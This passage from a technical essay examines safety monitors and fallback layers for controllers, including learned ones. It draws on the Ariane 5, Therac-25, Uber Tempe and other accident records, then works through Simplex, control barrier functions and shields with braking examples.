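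Different programs can also receive the same bad input. SpaceWar's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) reports that another Ariane 5 deviated from its trajectory on 25 January 2018 because both of its inertial units had been given the same incorrect value. Even if the two units had run different software, both programs would have started from that value, and a monitor that only compared their outputs might have detected no disagreement.

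### What a monitor would have needed

The check in the main computer is the closest of the six fixes to a separate safety monitor, and the only one that clearly would not have saved the flight. The Board did not assess a separate monitor in its public report, so the following is an inference from the facts it established.

The on-board computer could have exposed the diagnostic bit pattern as false with a simple limit on how much attitude readings could change from one to the next. Readings arrived in cycles of 72 milliseconds, and a large launcher cannot turn far in that time. Le Lann thinks the computer should have masked faulty values, for instance by majority vote. If up to *f* units may send wrong data in unspecified ways, the number of units *n* must satisfy *n* > 2*f*, so tolerating one such unit takes three. But voting only works if a majority of the units work correctly, and three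 identical SRIs would all have stopped. Le Lann accepts that neither adding more units of the same kind nor keeping error messages apart from flight data would have saved flight 501.

Detecting the false readings could not have helped on its own, because both inertial units had stopped and the computer would have had nothing to replace the readings with. It could have held the nozzles still or kept using the last valid attitude, and either might have avoided the sudden swing. But a launcher needs continual steering corrections, and O'Halloran describes Ariane 5 without its inertial data as "flying blind".

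To save the mission, a monitor would have needed attitude data from a source independent of both SRIs. This source would have had to be aligned before lift-off and running throughout, since the SRIs could not recover their attitude after a shutdown in flight. The launcher would also have needed a fallback controller that could use the data to fly the rest of the ascent.

The fallback would have had to take over quickly. Tim Furniss of *Flight International* reported that the booster nozzles swung to their 6-degree limit and that the launcher began to break up two seconds later. That is about 28 of the SRI's data cycles, which might be enough time for a computer to switch controllers but not for a person to work out what had happened. A monitor that waited until the launcher reached a dangerous angle would have had even less time.

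A monitor with independent sensors could still have relied on an outdated assumption. If the programme had also reused a monitor from Ariane 4 with a limit on horizontal velocity, it could have treated a normal flight as an emergency and intervened, because Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The SRI's shutdown had the same effect on the launcher as such a false alarm.

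Flight 501 already had something like a monitor with a fallback. The on-board computer monitored the active SRI for failure and was set to switch to the standby. This would have worked well against a broken gyroscope or a failed processor. It did not help here because the standby ran the same software on much the same measurements and had stopped one data cycle earlier.

Another protective system on the rocket did work. Robert Baber, in *The Ariane 5 explosion*, describes the self-destruct mechanism as an on-board monitor that detected the break-up and ignited the charges. It could detect the break-up without attitude data and respond without steering. Its designers could give it an exact condition and a workable response because it only had to limit the danger from a launcher that was already lost.

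### How much of this carries over to learned controllers

The accident most strongly supports stating a component's assumptions and checking them again before reuse. Jézéquel and Meyer, Le Lann and Nuseibeh all arrive at a version of this practice, despite their disagreements, and the Board asked for it too. It also suits a learned controller, whose training covers only some conditions. A company that moves the controller to a new vehicle or country relies on an assumption about those conditions, perhaps one that nobody has written down. For BH, the assumption would fit into one or two inequalities. Nobody can write such inequalities for the scenes that a camera-based driving network handles safely, so the aim is easier to apply to learned controllers than the method is.

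Ariane 5 also supports the case for containing faults, more directly than any other part of the argument for safety layers. An error in a routine that no longer had any use stopped two computers that the rocket could not fly without. Engineers who expect a learned component to fail in ways they cannot list have at least as much reason to keep its failures from spreading. However, separating components to contain faults is not the same as monitoring them.

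A monitor's response to a failed check deserves as much attention as the condition it checks. In a 1997 newsgroup post, Garlington quotes Dewar, who thought run-time checking was worthwhile overall but had "a bit of a dark side, as the Ariane experience showed". Garlington agreed that exceptions are "not a magic wand with respect to safety". Neither man opposed checks, but both held that somebody has to decide what the machine will do when a check fails, and has to reconsider that decision when the software moves to a different machine.

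The Ariane case is weak evidence for adding a monitor if the proposal does not specify what the monitor will sense or what will take over. It is not good evidence against monitors either, because flight 501 never had one with independent attitude data and a working fallback. A designer can use the accident to question a proposed safety layer, especially about what it shares with the component it guards. The designer would have to study systems that had such layers to find out whether they prevent more accidents than they cause.

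## Other accidents: checks that were taken away and checks that did harm

Ariane 5's conversion never had a protective check in service, so flight 501 is not an example of designers removing a check that works. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, is a closer example. An earlier model contained one of the same programming errors, but it also had hardware protection that the Therac-25 lacked, and the error injured nobody on that model.

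### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made from the electrons. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened it before it reached the patient.

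The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build the earlier Therac-20 around a machine that could work without a computer. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which block an action unless a condition holds, and separate circuits that monitored the beam. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL left out programming errors on the ground that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10<sup>−11</sup> and gave no justification.

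One fatal software error was discovered at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed corrections made during most of that time. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The first patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) and may have received 16,500 to 25,000. He and a second patient died of their overdoses.

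An overflow contributed to a later overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine was being set up, a routine ran hundreds of times and each time added one to an 8-bit variable called Class3. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. Eight bits can only count to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable wrapped round to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button when Class3 was zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for a guide light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Unlike the overflow on Ariane 5, which the computer detected before shutting down, this one went undetected and disabled a check. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value instead of counting.

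After the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same error in his Therac-20, which ran related software, and found it. When new students corrected their entries in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses and tripped its breakers, and the protective circuits kept the beam off. Accident records rarely allow such a direct comparison, but the two models differed in other ways and the comparison covers only the Tyler error.

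Hardware protection can also work against errors that nobody has found. After the Tyler accidents, AECL planned changes that included a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the cause. The clinics did not yet have these changes in January 1987, when a different error caused the Yakima overdose. An AECL manager said that the changes would have prevented it. The final repairs included the circuit, an independent sensor for the turntable's position and an interlock that kept the beam off when the position was wrong. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not be certain that all the dangerous software errors were gone, but he was confident that the new protection would prevent catastrophic results.

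Miller's reasoning supports safety layers better than anything in the Ariane case, because it does not require a list of the software's faults. The dangerous condition must still be easy to state and measure, as too much radiation in one pulse is.

Some of the Therac-25's checks worked badly. In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped itself and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The software classed the stop as a minor pause, so the operator could resume with one key. She did, as she had after many harmless pauses, and the patient received a second dose. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The dose display also misled the operator, because too intense a beam saturated the chambers that measured it, and they then registered a low dose.

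Too much confidence in a repair also did harm. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the fault. It then claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at the Yakima hospital later cited this figure to explain why they had not suspected the machine when an earlier patient developed a burn. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985, but AECL did not agree to add one until after the second Yakima overdose.

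Leveson and Turner advise designers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also blame poor software practice, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up reports, and they warn against attributing the accidents to a single cause. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written about thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may have the same fault it is supposed to contain.

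### The Uber test car in Arizona

The accident that most closely matches the argument about learned controllers happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the system's record of the last seconds. Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

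| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
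| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it lost the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. It also assumed unknown objects would stay where they were, and it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk.

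The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then held back emergency braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the person in the driver's seat time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

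Removing the delay alone would not have allowed full braking before impact, because Uber also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 metres per second cubed, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties.

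The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both functions worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's system was in control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to decide between competing commands.

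Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software had registered the emergency. But City Safety would have braked hard, and slowing the car would also have given the woman longer to walk clear.

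These results come from the system's manufacturer and assume that its sensors worked ideally. When the simulated braking began, the car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which City Safety could avoid or lessen collisions with pedestrians. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model at the correct speed, and the Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

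The NTSB concluded that switching off City Safety without replacing its full capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy". But it gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The company had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, which left a single person as the fallback for its software.

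Uber later solved the technical conflict between the two braking systems. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. City Safety now stayed on during testing. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no rise in false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

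The case is good evidence for keeping an independent safety layer around a learned driving system, but weaker evidence that the layer must be non-learned. City Safety used a camera as well as radar to recognise pedestrians, and the recognition software may itself have been trained. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that guards for machines such as self-driving cars often need AI to perceive their surroundings.

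Non-learned parts of Uber's system failed along with the learned part. The changing classifications would have mattered much less if the software had kept the object's earlier positions. The braking delay and the rule that discarded those positions were design choices that engineers could inspect and change, and Uber changed both after the crash.

### Checks that rejected the truth

A plausibility check rejects readings that seem impossible, usually to protect a system from a broken sensor. On 12 May 1997, such a check hindered the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami. While levelling off near West Palm Beach, Florida, the aircraft lost too much speed, stalled and rolled violently. According to an NTSB letter to the US aviation regulator, computers called symbol generator units process the sensor readings and control the pilots' main displays.

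The units' software treated very rapid changes in attitude as a sign of bad data. Accounts of the incident usually give the threshold for roll as 40 degrees a second, a rate that airliners rarely reach. Flight 903 was actually rolling that fast, so the units reset themselves, and the displays of attitude, airspeed and heading went blank while the pilots were trying to regain control.

One passenger was seriously injured, and the aircraft landed with minor damage. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use the proper stall recovery technique. It did not blame the displays for the upset, but the check made an existing emergency harder to handle. According to Aviation Week's *Safety Board Wants Changes In Airbus Flight Display Software*, the NTSB was concerned that losing all primary flight information during an upset could critically affect the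 pilots' ability to recover.

A second protective device on the same flight also met conditions it was not designed for. A limiter on the A300 reduces how far the rudder can move as airspeed rises, from 30 degrees at 165 knots and below to 9.3 degrees at 250 knots. When the NTSB re-examined this flight's data after a later A300 accident, it found that the rudder had moved beyond these limits. The limiter could only keep up with moderate changes in airspeed, and during the upset the airspeed had risen rapidly while someone was apparently pressing hard on a rudder pedal. A table of airspeeds and angles would not have shown this weakness, because each limit in it was correct for steady flight.

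Software can also discard a valid warning because another component appears to be working. On 8 February 2005 a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340, registration G-VATL, was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine lost power for lack of fuel and a second began to falter. Other tanks still held fuel, but the computer that controlled fuel transfer had stopped moving it to the engines' tanks. A separate source of data could have triggered a low-fuel warning. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the aircraft's warning computer had disregarded this source because it registered at least one of the two main fuel computers as still working.

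The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely. The rule was reasonable if a working fuel computer would reliably report low fuel, but this one could appear healthy when its important outputs had failed. The investigators recommended that large aircraft have a low-fuel warning independent of the system that controls and measures the fuel.

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 after a software check rejected correct altitude measurements. According to the company, the measured altitude jumped when the lander flew over the rim of a crater and the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres. To guard against a faulty altitude sensor, the software rejected any measurement too far from its own estimate, so it discarded the new readings and continued to use the estimate.

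This filter could not easily recover from its mistake. In simplified form, it rejected a measurement when

|h<sub>measured</sub> − h<sub>estimated</sub>| > limit.

The measurements were supposed to correct the estimate. Once the software stopped using them, the estimate stayed wrong, so the difference stayed large and the filter kept rejecting true readings. The estimated altitude reached zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant, and then fell.

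The company had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach. The accident closely resembles Ariane 5. In both cases, engineers had designed the software to respond to faulty hardware, but the vehicle flew a different route and the software treated a real value as a fault.

Making such filters more permissive would not solve the problem, because they would discard fewer true readings but let more false ones through. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident off Australia to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in sensor data.

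### The assumptions inside a check

A plausibility check relies on a judgement about whether an extreme reading is more likely to come from a failed sensor or a real event, and that depends on the circumstances. Suppose, with invented figures, that in an hour of ordinary flight a sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely showing a roll rate above 40 degrees a second, and the aircraft has a 1 in 10 million chance of really rolling that fast. A reading above the threshold is then about 100 times as likely to be false as true. But if the aircraft has stalled, the chance of a real roll at that rate might be 1 in 10, which would make the same reading about 10,000 times as likely to be true as false.

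The threshold on flight 903 may therefore have suited almost all A300 flying and still have been wrong in an upset, when pilots most need their displays. Ordinary flights would not have exposed the mistake. They would only have made the check seem harmless, much as successful Ariane 4 flights seemed to confirm the reasoning about the horizontal bias.

Accidents like these can happen without any part breaking. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that meet their own requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. They count Ariane 5 among the system failures. The display units on flight 903 and the lunar lander's filter also did what their designers intended.

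A designer who adds a monitor to a learned controller must therefore state the operating conditions of both, and test the monitor in emergencies as well as in normal use. A display that marked the roll rate as doubtful but kept showing it, in line with the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's advice on sensors, would have given the pilots more information than a blank screen. That policy works better for a human pilot than for a computer that acts on every number it receives.

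### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study accidents, so they rarely see the checks that prevented one. The Chicago Therac-20 had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when new students were using it. The staff considered this a nuisance, but the interlocks were preventing a dangerous beam. Borger traced the cause only after Therac-20 users had heard about the Tyler deaths. Without those deaths, people might never have recognised what the interlocks were doing.

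This biases the record against checks. If a check prevents 50 accidents and causes one, the files will contain only one report, which will identify the check as the cause. If designers had left the check out, there would be 50 reports, and some might not mention that a check could have helped. Comparing the number of cases in which checks did harm with the number in which designers removed them would therefore prove nothing, particularly when people chose the cases to illustrate a point.

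Many failures are never investigated. Leveson and Turner cite a US General Accounting Office study which found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Leveson acknowledges in *Medical Devices* that even the Therac-25 accidents had no official investigation, so what is known about AECL's software development is incomplete.

A failure rate also needs a denominator. Calculating how often a monitor misses a danger requires the number of dangers it faced, and calculating its rate of false alarms requires the time it ran with no danger present. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that number does not show how often a pedestrian stepped into a car's path, or how often City Safety would have braked unnecessarily if it had been switched on.

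Long service provides only some of the missing information. Littlewood and Rushby point out that industrial evidence on systems with differently designed channels takes years to accumulate, and even then is hard to turn into a reliability figure. They add that a method's average benefit, even where it is known, is little help in judging how reliable a particular system is.

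## What can be proved about a controller inside a safety layer

For some machines, engineers can prove that a safety layer keeps the machine safe, even though accident files cannot show how often such layers fail. The proof covers every command the learned controller could give, including commands that no test has produced, so engineers don't need to list the controller's faults. It depends on assumptions about the machine, its sensors and its surroundings, any of which can be false.

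### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture was developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s to address a problem unrelated to neural networks: factories were running outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted an improvement its own researchers had demonstrated. The last attempt to change the plant's code had stopped the process completely.

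Voting among duplicate computers did not allow safe software upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the old software outvoted the new. If they upgraded a majority, the new software won the vote even when a bug made its commands wrong. Sha and colleagues proposed running two different controllers, which could give different commands as long as both met the same safety requirements. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents the design as a way to change control software while the system is running.

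Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

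Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no quick test of whether a steering command, for example, is right. In Sha's design, the monitor rejects a command if it might put the machine in a state that the simple controller can't handle, and otherwise gives it "the benefit of doubt".

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine.
2. At regular intervals the safety monitor reads the machine's state and works out every state it could reach before the next check.
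3. If the fallback controller could keep the machine safe from all of those states, the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge.
4. If not, the monitor switches to the fallback controller immediately. It may switch back once the machine is well clear of danger.

Nesti and colleagues point out that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. Designers therefore usually require an extra margin or a minimum time before the untrusted controller takes over again.

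Sha's in-service example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and new. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Neither controller is learned, so the 777 is a precedent for this arrangement but not for using it around a neural network.

### The recoverable set and the induction

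The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of safe states. A car moving at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes cannot stop it in time.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the recoverable set. Let C be the set of safe states, and let S<sub>0</sub> be a smaller set in which the fallback controller can keep the system indefinitely, such as "stopped short of the obstacle". A state is in the recoverable set if the fallback controller, starting from that state, keeps the system in C for a fixed time T and has it in S<sub>0</sub> at the end of that time.

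The guarantee that the machine is in a recoverable state at every check follows by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and every step from one check to the next keeps it in one.

- The machine starts in a recoverable state.
- Suppose it is in a recoverable state at one check. If the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge, every state the machine could reach before the next check is recoverable, so the machine will still be in a recoverable state then.
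- If the monitor switches instead, the fallback controller takes over from a recoverable state and can keep the machine safe from there.

The machine is also safe between checks, because the monitor accounts for everything the machine could do in the interval. The argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller picks its commands, so the conclusion holds even if the controller is badly trained or an attacker has taken it over.

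Engineers rarely know the exact recoverable set, so they have to estimate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. The monitor may switch too late if the estimate is too large, while an estimate that is too small keeps the machine safe but makes the monitor switch early and wastes much of what the learned controller can do.

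### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. The monitor checks every *τ* seconds, the car cannot accelerate faster than *a*, and the fallback controller can always brake at *b* or harder. If the monitor does nothing at this check, the worst command the untrusted controller can give is full acceleration until the next one. The car would cover vτ + aτ<sup>2</sup>/2 in that time and reach a speed of v + aτ, from which it needs (v + aτ)<sup>2</sup>/(2b) to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the gap falls to

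vτ + aτ<sup>2</sup>/2 + (v + aτ)<sup>2</sup>/(2b).

With v = 20 m/s, τ = 0.1 s, a = 3 m/s<sup>2</sup> and b = 6 m/s<sup>2</sup>, the three terms are 2.0 m, 0.015 m and 34.3 m, which add up to about 36.4 m. The monitor's only inputs are the gap and the speed, and a few lines of code can do the arithmetic.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses the same formula in its driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules also cover a moving car in front, and subtract the distance that car would need to stop under its hardest braking. If it is also travelling at 20 m/s and cannot brake harder than 8 m/s<sup>2</sup>, they subtract 25 m, and a gap of 11.4 m is enough. The shorter gap depends on the additional assumption that the car in front cannot slow down faster than this, which fails if it hits a parked lorry and stops almost at once.

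Computers can check proofs of this kind. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses KeYmaera X, a proof tool for programs that control physical motion, on a design with a comfortable everyday controller and a safety controller that may brake harder. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies KeYmaera X to a controller from Autoware, an open-source driving system. The paper redoes an earlier proof from scratch because newer versions of KeYmaera X lacked some of the commands that proof used. It also proves that the vehicle can reach its target. Safety proofs need this addition because a car that never moves also satisfies the braking rule.

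Suppose the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s<sup>2</sup>. The car then needs about 70.7 m to stop. If the monitor still switches at 36.4 m, the car can hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 32 mph. The algebra is still correct, but the proof no longer applies because the brakes are weaker than it assumes, much as the reasoning about BH held for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's. The designer could always assume icy roads, but then on dry roads the car would start braking at nearly twice the necessary distance.

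### Correcting commands with a control barrier function

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive in the region the designer wants to keep the machine in and zero at the edge. The safety layer requires that *h* never fall faster than αh, where α is a positive constant:

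dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly it is allowed to approach. Under this rule *h* stays at or above h(0)e<sup>−αt</sup>, which never becomes negative. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) states the general theorem that a machine that starts inside the region remains there if every command satisfies the condition.

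For the car, a suitable choice is h = gap − v<sup>2</sup>/(2b), the distance that would be left over if it braked now. The gap shrinks at rate *v*, and with acceleration *u* the braking distance grows at rate vu/b, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/b.

Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives the highest acceleration the layer permits:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s<sup>2</sup> and α = 1 per second, the limit tightens like this:

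| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 63.3 m | 30 m | 3 m/s<sup>2</sup> |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s<sup>2</sup> |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s<sup>2</sup> |

If the learned controller's command is below the limit, the layer passes it through unchanged. Otherwise the layer substitutes the limit. For a machine with several controls, the layer must solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the controller's. A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 5, the layer lets the car hold its speed until the gap is 37.3 m. The formula assumes continuous correction, so a computer that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin, as the Simplex monitor does.

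Choosing *h* is difficult. Setting it to the gap minus the braking distance works, because full braking then satisfies the condition whenever *h* is zero or more. The gap alone does not work, because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The condition then becomes a speed limit of α times the gap, and no command can change the car's speed instantly to meet it. For a machine with many moving parts, finding an *h* whose condition can be met whenever *h* is zero or more can be a research problem.

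Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small computers, partly because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can make such filters turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. The optimisation may also have no solution if two constraints conflict, or may not produce one in time.

### Shields

A shield blocks actions that could lead to a forbidden state. In its basic form, it uses a finite model, which lists the states and what each action does in each of them. The designer marks the forbidden states, then marks every state from which no action reliably avoids a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. The procedure must end because the list is finite. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

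A toy version of the car shows why the repetition matters. The road is divided into cells. At each step the car can raise its speed by one, hold it or lower it by one, and then it moves forward as many cells as its new speed. Suppose its speed is 3 and there are five free cells before the obstacle.

| Action | Free cells left afterwards | Free cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 4 | 1 | 6 | Blocks it |
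| Hold at 3 | 2 | 3 | Blocks it |
| Slow to 2 | 3 | 1 | Allows it |

None of the three actions causes a collision with the obstacle in this step, so a one-step check would allow them all, even though two of them make a later collision unavoidable.

Finite models suit games and simple robots better than cars on real roads, because the number of states multiplies with every quantity the model includes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) extracts shields from proofs about continuous motion instead, and leaves some quantities open for the shield to fill in during operation. One of its examples is a train that must stop before position *e*. The brakes can deliver *B*, but an influence that varies along the track can weaken them by up to *F*. The train at position *x* is safe if

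x + v<sup>2</sup>/(2(B − F)) ≤ e.

With invented values of B = 1 m/s<sup>2</sup>, F = 0.4 m/s<sup>2</sup> and a speed of 30 m/s, the train needs 750 m to stop. If its observations justified a bound of 0.1 m/s<sup>2</sup> for the whole stretch ahead, 500 m would be enough. A car could use a similar method to learn that the road is slippery. The guarantee then depends on a statistical estimate and on the quality of the data behind it.

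### The premises of the guarantee

Simplex, barrier functions and shields share the same premises, which the braking example makes concrete.

- The estimate of the machine's state is correct, or its error has a known limit. If the gap sensor can read up to 2 m too long, adding 2 m to the switching distance restores the proof. No such margin exists for an obstacle that the sensors miss altogether.
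- The model of the machine's motion is valid. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, point out that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so that the original Simplex design may not work for it. A worn brake has the same effect on the example as ice.
- The fallback controller works when the monitor calls on it, and the untrusted controller cannot interfere with it.
- There is enough time to check, switch and act. If the checking interval and the delay in the brakes add up to 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s, the switching distance rises from 36.4 m to 48.9 m.
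- The property in the proof captures the hazard. The braking rule prevents a collision with the obstacle ahead, and would allow the car to brake so sharply that a lorry hits it from behind.

Ordinary engineering can do much to keep the fallback available and the monitor on time. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a crash or an attack on the network's side does not stop the fallback controller. In the design by Jäger and colleagues, the monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. That leaves a comfortable margin, although measurements can't prove that the monitor will never take longer.

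It is harder to ensure that the model is accurate. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that a verified controller can still be unsafe on the real machine if its designers optimised it for a slightly inaccurate model. Optimising for cost tends to use up the margins that would have absorbed the error, which is a reason to keep the fallback controller simple.

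*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes an early Simplex project in which small automated cars sometimes collided, partly because of the camera system that located them. Crenshaw's design made that system report its confidence in the cars' positions, and the cars stopped when confidence was low. This works if confidence is low whenever the reported positions are wrong, which is hard to achieve with a neural network.

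Designers can cover more hazards by adding more safety properties. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, includes a theorem that the whole system keeps all its safety properties if each protected module keeps its own and the modules meet certain conditions for being combined. The theorem covers only properties that someone has written down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a Simplex layer around large general-purpose models and still lists writing the specifications as an open problem.

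### Working out the switch at run time

The basic Simplex rule depends on what the fallback controller can do, so the monitor may intervene when the learned controller would have been fine. For example, at 36.4 m the network might have been about to steer round the obstacle. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common weakness of fallback-based methods and compare ways of reducing it.

At each check, model predictive shielding simulates the untrusted controller for one interval and the fallback controller after that. It lets the untrusted controller continue if the simulated machine stays safe and ends up in S<sub>0</sub>. Gatekeeper instead tries many times for switching to the fallback and picks the latest one that works. If a car is halfway over a level crossing, braking after one more interval would leave it on the tracks. Model predictive shielding would therefore reject that plan and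 brake at once, which would also leave the car on the tracks. Gatekeeper could find that the car is safe if it drives on for two seconds and then stops. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the untrusted controller continue in every state where model predictive shielding does, and it may do so in others.

However, these simulations have to predict the untrusted controller's commands until the planned switch, whereas the braking rule allowed for any command. The commands are easy to predict if the controller responds only to position and speed. If the controller is a network that steers by camera, the simulation would also have to predict the images. The method therefore gives up some of the independence from the network that made the original guarantee attractive.

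Jäger and colleagues do the heavy calculation before deployment, when they prove recoverable sets for several fallback controllers under many narrow ranges of conditions. At run time, the monitor combines the results that fit the current situation and picks among the fallback controllers. For the car, this would be like storing one proof for dry roads and another for ice. The monitor then doesn't need to use worst-case assumptions everywhere, but it must be able to detect the current conditions.

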